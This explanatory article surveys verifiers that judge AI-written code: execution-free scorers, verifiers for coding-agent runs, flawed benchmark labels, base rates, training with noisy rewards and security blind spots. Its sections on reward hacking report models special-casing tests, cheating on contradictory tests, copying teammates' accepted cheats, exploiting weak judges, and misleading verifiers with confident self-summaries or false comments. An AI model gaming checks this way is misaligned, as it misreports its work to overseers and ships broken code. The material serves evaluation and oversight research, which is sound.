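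The verifiers trained on 50,000 easy lists of programs written by small models (6.7 to 9 billion parameters). The four evaluation sets use different problems from the training set, and three of them also differ from it in one other way. The table gives list accuracy, the share of lists in which the verifier picks the correct program, for verifiers of three sizes trained with the full recipe.

| Evaluation set | Change from the training data | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
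|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | New problems only | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Stronger generators | Programs by models with 27 to 70 billion parameters | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Near-correct distractors | Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Misleading edits | False claims about the code | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

Guessing would give 32.1%, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, because the four list lengths are equally common. The smallest verifier is therefore not much better than chance on its two hardest sets, while the largest is far above chance on all four sets.

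The misleading edits don't change what the program does. Some add a claim to incorrect programs, for instance that the code is correct, that it is the contest's reference solution or that an experienced developer wrote it. Others call the correct program wrong, attribute it to a junior developer or add comments describing an error it doesn't contain. The researchers tried twelve edits on untrained models and kept the six that misled them most. The 14B verifier lost about four points to these edits, compared with almost ten for the 7B verifier. This is a good result, but nobody searched for edits that would fool this verifier specifically, as an attacker or a model in training might.

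#### Ranking the whole list

A verifier that serves as a reward model also has to rank the wrong programs, since the model in training learns from them too. To measure this, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had the verifier compare every pair of programs in a list and counted how many comparisons each program won. They then compared the order by wins with the order by pass rate, using Kendall's tau:

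τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D))

C is the number of pairs that the two orders rank the same way, D is the number they rank in opposite ways, and T is the number of pairs with equal wins. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed one −1, and an uninformative one about 0. Suppose four programs, listed from best to worst by pass rate, win 3, 1, 2 and 0 comparisons. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

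The 14B verifier averaged 0.60 both on the held-out set and with stronger generators, but only 0.31 on lists with near-correct distractors. So a verifier can pick the right program from two thirds of these hard lists and still rank the others poorly. The measure may explain part of the drop, because pass rates of, say, 75% and 80% can differ by a single test, which is weak evidence of which program is better.

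#### Can it check a stronger model?

The verifier's 83.7% accuracy on programs from stronger generators is the most relevant figure for overseeing a strong model with a weaker one. These generators have about two to five times as many parameters as the verifier, and it never trained on their programs, yet its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

But a larger generator isn't necessarily better at programming than the verifier. The verifiers started from versions of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to reason step by step from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The generators are models from 2024 or earlier that answer without long reasoning. The 14B verifier may well be better at contest problems than some of the models it checked.

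The lists with stronger generators are also all easy, meaning that every wrong program fails at least half of the tests. As models improve, more of their remaining mistakes are probably subtle, so a realistic test set would combine stronger generators with near-correct programs, which none of the four sets does. Near-correct programs alone lowered accuracy to 66.8%.

The verifier can also rely on one program in every list being correct, so it can succeed by picking the least suspicious candidate or eliminating the others, without establishing that its choice works. It never has to reject the whole list, as it should when every candidate is wrong.

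In a further experiment, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write 16 solutions to each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, another collection of contest problems. Each verifier then chose one solution per problem.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 15.6% |
| By the 1.5B verifier, full recipe | 19.9% |
| By the 7B verifier, full recipe | 22.8% |
| By the 14B verifier, full recipe | 24.8% |
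| By running every solution on the tests | 26.2% |

The best verifier achieved 87% of the possible improvement, an impressive result without running any code. About three quarters of its choices were still wrong, nearly all because none of the 16 solutions was right. Those failures are the fault of the model that wrote the code when the verifier only has to pick the best solution, but if it were deciding whether code is safe to use, each would be a wrong program that it accepted.

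Contest problems are also unusually easy to judge from text because the statement is complete, the program doesn't depend on other code, and the programs in the training lists average about 200 tokens. Venkatkrishna and colleagues acknowledge that such a verifier would be most useful where code is harder to run, and that they did not test it there.

### What each part of the training adds

The full recipe uses reinforcement learning. For each list, the model writes 16 answers, each with its own reasoning. An answer that picks the correct program earns 1, a wrong choice earns 0, and an answer in the wrong format loses 1. A method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

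advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The researchers removed one component of this recipe at a time. The figures are list accuracies averaged over the four evaluation sets.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
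|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning instead of long | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| No negative examples | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Offline instead of on-policy | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |

**Reasoning traces** matter most for the largest verifier, which loses 26 points without long ones. About 18 of these points come from raising the training limit on reasoning length from roughly 4,000 tokens to 16,000. The other eight are the difference between two models with the same limit. The short-reasoning model started as an ordinary instruction-following Qwen2.5, while the long-reasoning model had already been trained further on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some of the eight points could come from that earlier training.

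**Negative examples** are the wrong answers. The version trained without them learns to imitate only the model's correct answers, up to five per list. It scored 12 to 13 points lower than the full recipe at every model size, and at the larger sizes its training reward stopped rising or fell. On lists with near-correct distractors, however, the 14B version scored less than two points lower.

**On-policy training** means the model learns from answers it has just written. The offline alternative collects right and wrong answers in advance and trains on pairs of them with DPO (direct preference optimization), which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own probabilities. After offline training, the 1.5B model did worse than chance, mainly because only 43% of its answers contained a readable verdict, while the 14B model came within seven points of the full recipe.

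The offline recipe is attractive for a 14B model because it costs about a fifth as much as the full recipe. Venkatkrishna and colleagues put its cost at $7.09 per training step, including data preparation, compared with $36.99 for the full one. Over 781 training steps, that comes to about $5,500 instead of $29,000.

The cheaper verifier does much worse than the full recipe in some conditions, which the average doesn't show. It matched the full recipe on near-correct distractors (67.6% against 66.8%), but scored nine points lower with stronger generators (74.4% against 83.7%) and almost 13 points lower with misleading edits (71.1% against 83.7%). A team that checks code from a familiar model could reasonably use the cheaper verifier. The full recipe seems worth the extra money for overseeing a stronger model, or one that might describe its own work misleadingly.

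The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The starting model also matters a great deal. With the full recipe, a verifier built on Olmo 3, another 7B model, averaged 76.1%, 11 points more than the 7B model in the table. This gap is about as large as the effect of some of the training components, and it fits the general argument for transfer learning.

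### Teaching a model to trace execution

A reasoning verifier often has to work out what a program would do without running it. Models trained mainly on the text of programs are not very good at this, and training them on written explanations may only teach them to imitate the explanations. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model for correctly predicting individual steps of a program's execution.

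A language model wrote short Python programs that cover the language's built-in types and methods. Each program was then run to record which statement ran at each step and what every variable contained. From these records, software generates questions with a single right answer, such as which statement runs next, or what value or type a variable has after a step. For example, a question might ask what the faulty function returns for `shipping(50)`, and the answer is 5.

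The reward combines the program's final output with these intermediate questions:

reward = 2 × ((1 − α) × output + α × steps)

`output` is 1 if the model predicts the final result correctly and 0 otherwise, and `steps` is the share of intermediate questions it answers correctly. With α = 0.5, the value Tang and colleagues used, a model that gets the final result and seven of ten intermediate questions right scores 1.7 out of 2.

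The training raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on tests of execution reasoning from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly above the 77.9 that the 32-billion-parameter version scored without it. Most of the gain came from the earlier stages, since a model given the same initial fine-tuning but then rewarded only for final outputs already reached 76.3. The intermediate questions helped most with predicting the path through a program, where the score rose from 51.4 to 73.0.

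The skill also carried over to writing code, though the gain was modest. After a second stage of training on programming problems, the model averaged 57.1 on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for the version rewarded only for final outputs. These benchmarks don't measure how well the model judges code.

Better tracing should help a verifier detect odd behavior on a particular input, but the verifier still has to find that input and determine what the correct output would be (the oracle problem).

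### Scoring the work of coding agents

A coding agent works on a whole project, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Its verifier usually reads the task, the final code change and a record of the run, which includes the agent's comments, commands and command output. The verifier doesn't run any code, but the record may include results from tests the agent ran. These results give the verifier evidence that a scorer of contest programs lacks, although the agent chose which tests to run.

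Pan and colleagues trained a yes/no classifier on 2,636 runs, half of them successful. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) did the same with a larger collection of tasks in *R2E-Gym*, and Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) scaled the method to as many as 100,000 runs in *SWE-RM*. All three groups evaluated their verifiers by best-of-N selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, where hidden tests determine whether the agent has resolved the issue.

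| Verifier | Runs per task | Resolved with one run | Resolved with the verifier's choice | At least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Shum and colleagues, weaker agent | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | – |
| Shum and colleagues, stronger agent | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – |

Selection helped in every case, by 8 to 11 points. The first verifier still missed about half of the possible improvement, and the second missed almost three quarters. On contest programs, the best verifier missed only about an eighth, so judging real projects seems to be harder.

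#### Older verifiers on newer agents

A verifier trained on the SWE-Gym data had earlier added 11 points, but it didn't help when Shum and colleagues also tried it on their own agents, which are much stronger than the one it was built for. With the stronger of their agents, its choices resolved 65.4% of the issues, compared with 67.0% for a single run. With the weaker one, its choices resolved 51.2%, compared with 51.6%.

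Run length may explain much of this. Most earlier verifiers could read only about 32,000 tokens, and stronger agents produce longer runs. When the researchers limited their own verifier to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the runs and resolved 67.4% of the issues. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them and resolved 74.4%. The amount of training data also matters. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to include an unfamiliar failed run that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

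Even a verifier that can read everything may add little to a very strong agent. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 75.5% of the same issues alone. Using a general-purpose language model to choose among three runs raised this to only 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost, although perfect choices would have reached 82.2%. The study's alternative is a 4-billion-parameter verifier that checks selected steps while the agent is working. A version trained only to give scores reached 76.9% at 1.05 times the cost. An untrained version also reached 76.9%, but at 1.20 times the cost, so training reduced the cost here without resolving more issues. Results varied by about one point between repetitions, so even the 1.4-point gain over the agent alone is uncertain.

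#### What the score responds to

A verifier that reads the whole run may respond more to the agent's account of its work than to the work itself. Jain and colleagues examined a failed run that their verifier had accepted. The passages the verifier attended to most included the agent's announcement that the fix worked and a summary claiming it had handled edge cases. These passages resemble the misleading edits in the contest experiment, except that nobody was trying to deceive the verifier.

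Attention is weak evidence of what causes a verdict, so the researchers also trained verifiers with parts of the record removed. The verifier's choices resolved 42.8% of the issues when it saw the full record, but 37.6% when it saw only the final code change. Removing just the agent's written thoughts seems to have lowered the figure only to 41.4%, so most of the benefit of reading the run probably comes from something else, perhaps the output of the agent's commands, which is legitimate evidence. The concern is still serious if the verifier becomes a reward model, because an agent could then learn to write confident summaries to get a higher reward.

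Combining the scorer with tests reduces this risk. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write tests. Choosing candidates by those tests alone resolved 43.7% of the issues, about the same as the scorer. Many of the tests gave the same result for correct and incorrect changes, so candidates often tied. The combined method keeps the candidates with the highest scores, ranks them by the number of tests they pass, and uses the score to break ties. It resolved 51.0% of the issues, which suggests that the two verifiers make different mistakes.

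#### Why good selection is not enough for training

Shum and colleagues found two verifiers that were almost equally good at selection, adding 4.7 and 4.5 points, and used each as a reward model to train an agent. The agent improved steadily with one verifier, but training became unstable and collapsed with the other.

Selection depends only on which run gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all runs. The researchers therefore recommend two further measures. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Calibration error is the average gap between scores and actual success rates. If 60% of the runs with a score of 0.9 succeed, the gap for those runs is 0.3. The verifier that led to collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error.

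Their final verifier has an AUC of 0.77 on the stronger agent's runs, so it would score a failed run above a successful one about 23% of the time. Since the calculation mixes runs from all 500 tasks, some of the verifier's success could come from recognizing easy tasks rather than good solutions. The verifier's score still worked well as an addition to test results. An agent trained with test results alone resolved 51.8% of the issues, and one trained with both resolved 54.8%.

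#### Accepting or rejecting a single run

Hu and Chong trained a reasoning verifier that judges one run at a time, so it can reject every candidate. They first had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed runs on the same task and write an analysis of each. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,000 of these analyses. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on roughly 109,000 further runs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

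On 43,445 test runs, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. However, 66% of the test runs were successful, so accepting every run would also have scored 66%. On the R2E-Gym part of the test set, the final verifier scored 62%, below the 68% from accepting every run.

The original model caught only 51 of the 14,704 failed runs, while the final one caught 64% of them. Using the final model as a filter would make human review more efficient by reducing the share of failures among accepted runs from 34% to 18%, but it would also reject 15% of the successful runs.

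These results come from favourable conditions. The same agent produced the training and test runs, and Hu and Chong left out runs that exceeded 64,000 tokens or lacked a submitted change. They also split the data by issue rather than by project, so the verifier could have learned about many of the test projects during training. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and plan to add other agents and compare the verifier with frontier models.

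## How to read a verifier's score on functional correctness

A verifier's score measures how often its verdicts agree with a set of labels on one collection of programs. Hu and Chong's 78%, for example, is the rate of agreement with the recorded outcomes of a single agent's runs. Such a figure can mislead because the labels may be wrong, correct programs may be rarer in practice than in the test set, or the code may be written to pass the check without doing the task.

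### Wrong labels

Researchers usually label a program by running tests on it, so a label is wrong when the tests accept faulty code or reject correct code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that a lot of faulty code had passed the weak tests in HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program passed the tests even though it sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order.

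Liu and colleagues built HumanEval Plus, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. They had ChatGPT write more test inputs, altered these automatically to produce many others, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. They retested 26 models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. The largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval did better than it on the new tests. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

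#### OpenAI's two audits

Tests that reject correct code are also common. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

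In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three bugs.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. Studying failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong fixes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one in which an automated attacker looked for wrong fixes that would pass. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. Many of the tests therefore have gaps, but this figure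 doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent's mistakes pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit a few months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports 15% to 24% from an independent audit of the whole set, but counts only unsolvable tasks.

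The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An audit by agents alone may therefore miss many of these tests.

#### How the errors reach a trained verifier

Suppose a team trains a yes/no scorer on fixes labelled by the test that requires a function named `get_annotation`. Every correct fix with a different function name gets the label NO. If many training tasks have tests like this, the scorer may learn to recognize code that resembles the original developer's fix instead of code that works.

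Teams that train verifiers for coding agents build their tasks from GitHub projects in much the same way as SWE-bench, so their labels probably contain similar errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the automated attacker also succeeded on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, the collection Jain and colleagues used.

If the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, the verifier's score won't reveal them. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect verifier would score only 90%, while one that had learned the errors could score 100% and still be wrong about one program in ten. A verifier that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to those in the labels, would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

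To find such errors, people need to check a random sample of programs against the specification, including programs on which the verifier and the label agree. Checking only disagreements would miss the errors that the verifier has learned. Extra tests also help, but people have to check those too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference fix.

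### Base rates

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct programs it rejects, is 10%, and its miss rate, the share of wrong programs it accepts, is 20%. How much to trust an accepted program also depends on the base rate, the share of all programs that are correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 programs.

| | 70% are correct | 10% are correct |
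|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 630 of 700 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 60 of 300 | 180 of 900 |
| Accepted programs that are wrong | 60 of 690 (8.7%) | 180 of 270 (66.7%) |
| Rejected programs that are correct | 70 of 310 (22.6%) | 10 of 730 (1.4%) |
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 81% |

In general, if c is the base rate, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, then

share of accepted programs that are wrong = (1 − c)m / (c(1 − f) + (1 − c)m)

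Accuracy drops by only six points between the two cases, even though the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from about one in eleven to two in three. When only 10% of programs are correct, a verifier that rejected every program would still be 90% accurate.

Low base rates are common on hard tasks. In the LiveCodeBench experiment described earlier, only 15.6% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions were correct. At that rate, about 55% of the programs accepted by the verifier in this example would be wrong. Only 18% of the runs that Hu and Chong's verifier accepted were failures, partly because the agent usually succeeded. If the agent had succeeded 10% of the time and the verifier's error rates had stayed the same, 79% of the accepted runs would have been failures.

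A stronger code-writing model raises the base rate of correct answers, but its mistakes may be harder to spot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, and the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 80%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then falls from 35% to 19%. Accepting every answer from the stronger model would give 20%, so the verifier now barely reduces the share of wrong answers.

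The base rate is often unknown, and it is tempting to use the share of programs that the verifier accepts as an estimate. In the second column of the table, that would give 27% instead of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for the verifier's error rates. If p is the share accepted, the corrected estimate is

c = (p − m) / (1 − f − m) = (0.27 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.1

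The error rates have to come from a sample with trustworthy labels, because small mistakes in these rates can greatly change the estimated share of correct programs. If the miss rate were really 25%, accepting 27% of programs would mean that only about 3% were correct. A corrected estimate therefore needs a confidence interval.

### Code written to pass the check

An AI agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. One form is special-casing, in which the program treats the test inputs differently from all others. A `shipping` function that returned 0 for an order of exactly 80 euros and 5 for everything else would pass tests for orders of 80 and 20 euros but wrongly charge for an order of 90.

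In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat. They changed tests to contradict the task description and told the models to follow the description, so a model cheated whenever its program passed. With one expected value changed per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

Instructions had a large effect on cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and report flawed tests. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%, but adding an option to hand the task to a person reduced it to 9%. These tasks can't be passed without cheating, so the rates are probably much higher than on ordinary work.

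In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran similar experiments on newer models. When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see each other's work. Vaid traced the increase to that sentence. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

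How people describe or apply a verifier can change the code it has to judge. Its miss rate on unintentional mistakes may be far lower than its miss rate on code from an agent that knows how the verifier decides.

#### One model, three measurements

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

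| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure seems the best rule for judging whether the model did the task, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Every rule counts undetected cheating as success, so the result also depends on METR detecting it. A verifier's training data would have the same problem, because a cheating program that passed the tests would be labeled "correct".

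#### How to detect it

A good way to detect special-casing is to run tests that the agent has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then used hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs.

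Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but it also includes failures that don't come from gaming the tests. An agent may build two features that work separately but fail together because combining them is hard. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which would fit this explanation. Whatever its cause, the gap shows someone deciding whether to use the code how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

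A language model can also monitor an agent for cheating. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. An execution-free scorer gives an agent no tests to special-case, but the program's text can still mislead the scorer, as some edits did in *Aletheia*.

### Training a model with an imperfect verifier

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how many wrong rewards a model can tolerate during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the reward for each program was mainly the share of tests it passed. With a set probability, the researchers swapped passes and failures in every test result for all 16 programs.

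| Groups reversed | Best score on 90 other problems |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |

The untrained model scored 48.7%, so training still achieved nearly all of its usual gain with 30% of the groups reversed. Averaging two late checkpoints instead of taking the best score gives a similar result. The score drops by less than one point at up to 20% noise and by two points at 30%. However, the confidence interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points, and Plesner and colleagues stress that they have not established a general limit.

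Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of noise. Under GRPO, which scores each program relative to its group, it turns each program's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average signal is 60% of its normal size and still favours the better programs. At p = 0.5 (50% noise), it is zero, but the model still improved a little, probably because the researchers left a separate penalty for badly formatted answers unchanged. Noise that affected programs separately did more harm. The best score was 86.4% when the researchers reversed 10% of individual programs' results and 85.4% when they reversed 10% of individual test results.

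#### Why exploitable errors are worse

If a verifier's errors are random, a correct program still earns 1 − f − m more reward on average than a wrong one. For the verifier in the base-rate example, the difference is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The model learns more slowly, but it can't exploit the errors because no feature of a wrong program reliably earns a reward. Some models tolerate random errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B coped well with wrong rewards on 40% of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

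A verifier's systematic error can become more common during training. Suppose a verifier accepts any program containing a certain comment, and one program in 100 contains it at first. The verifier's error rate looks tiny, but wrong programs with the comment get a better reward than wrong programs without it, so training makes the comment more common. Eventually nearly every program may contain it, and the verifier would accept them all whether or not they are correct.

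Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect with arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did systematic rejections of correct answers, because the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. Systematic acceptances of wrong answers did more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model's accuracy normally reached 85.6%, but only 64.3% when any answer containing "Certainly" earned a reward, and 0.6% when the word was "python".

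"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The model could write "Certainly" and then solve the problem normally, but with "python" it learned to write code and invent the output. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, and a low rate could still lead to collapse.

These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues, whose controlled noise contained no persistent weakness that a model could learn to exploit. They also trained Qwen3 8B using rewards from language models that judged code by predicting test results without running it. Its best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. Qwen3 8B seems to have learned to exploit the smaller judge, but the researchers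 ran each judge only once and did not establish the cause.

Weaknesses in a verifier differ in how much they harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. But in another study they review, a model trained against a language-model judge came to output just the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

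Developers can guard against reward exploitation by continuing to check fresh programs from the model during training with a trusted method that never contributes to the model's reward. If the verifier's score rises while the trusted score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting an error in the verifier. Measuring the verifier once before training can't reveal this.

### What to report about a verifier

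Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that results from different studies are easier to compare. For a verifier of functional correctness, a report should state at least the following:

- **Label source:** which tests or people decided that each program was correct, and how many labels were wrong in a sample checked by hand.
- **Base rate:** the share of correct programs in the test set and the share expected in use.
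- **False alarms:** the share of correct programs rejected, with the number of correct programs tested.
- **Misses:** the share of wrong programs accepted, with the number of wrong programs tested. A miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if it comes from 50 wrong programs, and less than 3 points if it comes from 900.
- **Code from unseen models:** false alarms and misses for each model whose programs the verifier did not see in training, including models stronger than those it trained on. If the verifier will serve as a reward model, the report also needs these rates for programs written by a model trained against it.

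## Why a verifier of functional correctness misses security flaws

The function `read_note` passes its test, but it also lets a caller read files that are not notes. In a file path, `..` means the folder one level up, so a name that begins with `../` leads out of the notes folder:

```python
read_note("a.txt")               # opens notes/a.txt
read_note("../passwords.txt")    # opens passwords.txt, outside the folder
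```

Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

The severity of the flaw depends on who chooses the name. If only the computer's owner calls `read_note`, the flaw does no harm, because the owner could open the file anyway. If a website passes whatever a visitor types to `read_note`, the visitor can read any text file that the website's software can open. The function's code doesn't show which case applies.

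A safer version works out where the file really is and refuses to open it if it lies outside the folder:

```python
def read_note(name):
    folder = os.path.realpath(NOTES)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(folder, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([folder, path]) != folder:
        raise ValueError("not in the notes folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

Both versions return the same text for every ordinary note, so both pass the original test, and adding more tests with ordinary notes would not reveal a difference between them.

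### Sampling inputs and ruling out harm

A functional test suite checks that a program returns the expected output for each input in a small set, perhaps ten. A security requirement is that the program causes no harm on any input an attacker could send, and the number of those inputs has no practical limit.

Sampling works fairly well for functional faults because they tend to affect inputs that people use. If a fault affects a share q of ordinary inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen ordinary inputs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 10% and n = 30, that is about 4%. But hardly any ordinary user asks for a note called `../passwords.txt`, so q is close to zero for path traversal, and more tests of the same kind barely help. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works.

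A developer can add a test that requires `read_note("../passwords.txt")` to raise an error. This is worth doing, but it covers only one attack, which somebody has to think of first. A model that writes tests from the code could even make things worse by writing a fault-enforcing test that requires the function to return the contents of `passwords.txt`.

Some security requirements don't concern a function's output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that wrote a password check for Django, a Python web framework. When an account had no usable password, the agent's function returned immediately. The secure version runs a dummy check first so that it always takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker can find out which usernames exist by measuring response times. Tests of the return value can't detect this flaw, because both versions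 return the same value.

The task description often omits the security requirement too. For example, "Return the contents of a note" does not restrict reads to the folder. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates properties such as confidentiality under attack from functional correctness and calls them security correctness. A verifier that compares code with its description can therefore work perfectly and still approve the original `read_note`.

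Functional verifiers are trained on labels that come from tests, so both versions of `read_note` are labelled "correct". A perfect functional verifier accepts every working program, secure or not. Used as a security verifier on working programs, it has a false-alarm rate f of 0 and a miss rate m of 1, so the average reward advantage of a secure program, 1 − f − m, is zero. Best-of-N selection would choose between the two versions at random, and training on this reward would not favour the safer one.

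Real scorers are not perfect functional verifiers, though, and some may have learned something about security during training, for instance from bug fixes that also made the code more secure.

### Themis: one benchmark for function and security

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 reward models on roughly 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby). Each pair comes with a task description and differs on one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. A model is right if it gives the better program the higher score, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

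Of the 991 security pairs, 769 come from GitHub. Each of these pairs contains the same file before and after a developer fixed a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues used only single-file changes that the project had accepted and not reversed. Several language models had to agree on the purpose of each change, and a language model then wrote a task description for each pair.

| Reward model | Main purpose | Functional correctness | Security |
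|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Code | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| AceMath-72B | Mathematics | 84.8% | 56.2% |
| CodeScaler-8B | Code | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | General | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| Athene-70B | General | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Themis-0.6B | Code, all five criteria | 77.0% | 87.7% |
| Themis-8B | Code, all five criteria | 91.8% | 93.3% |

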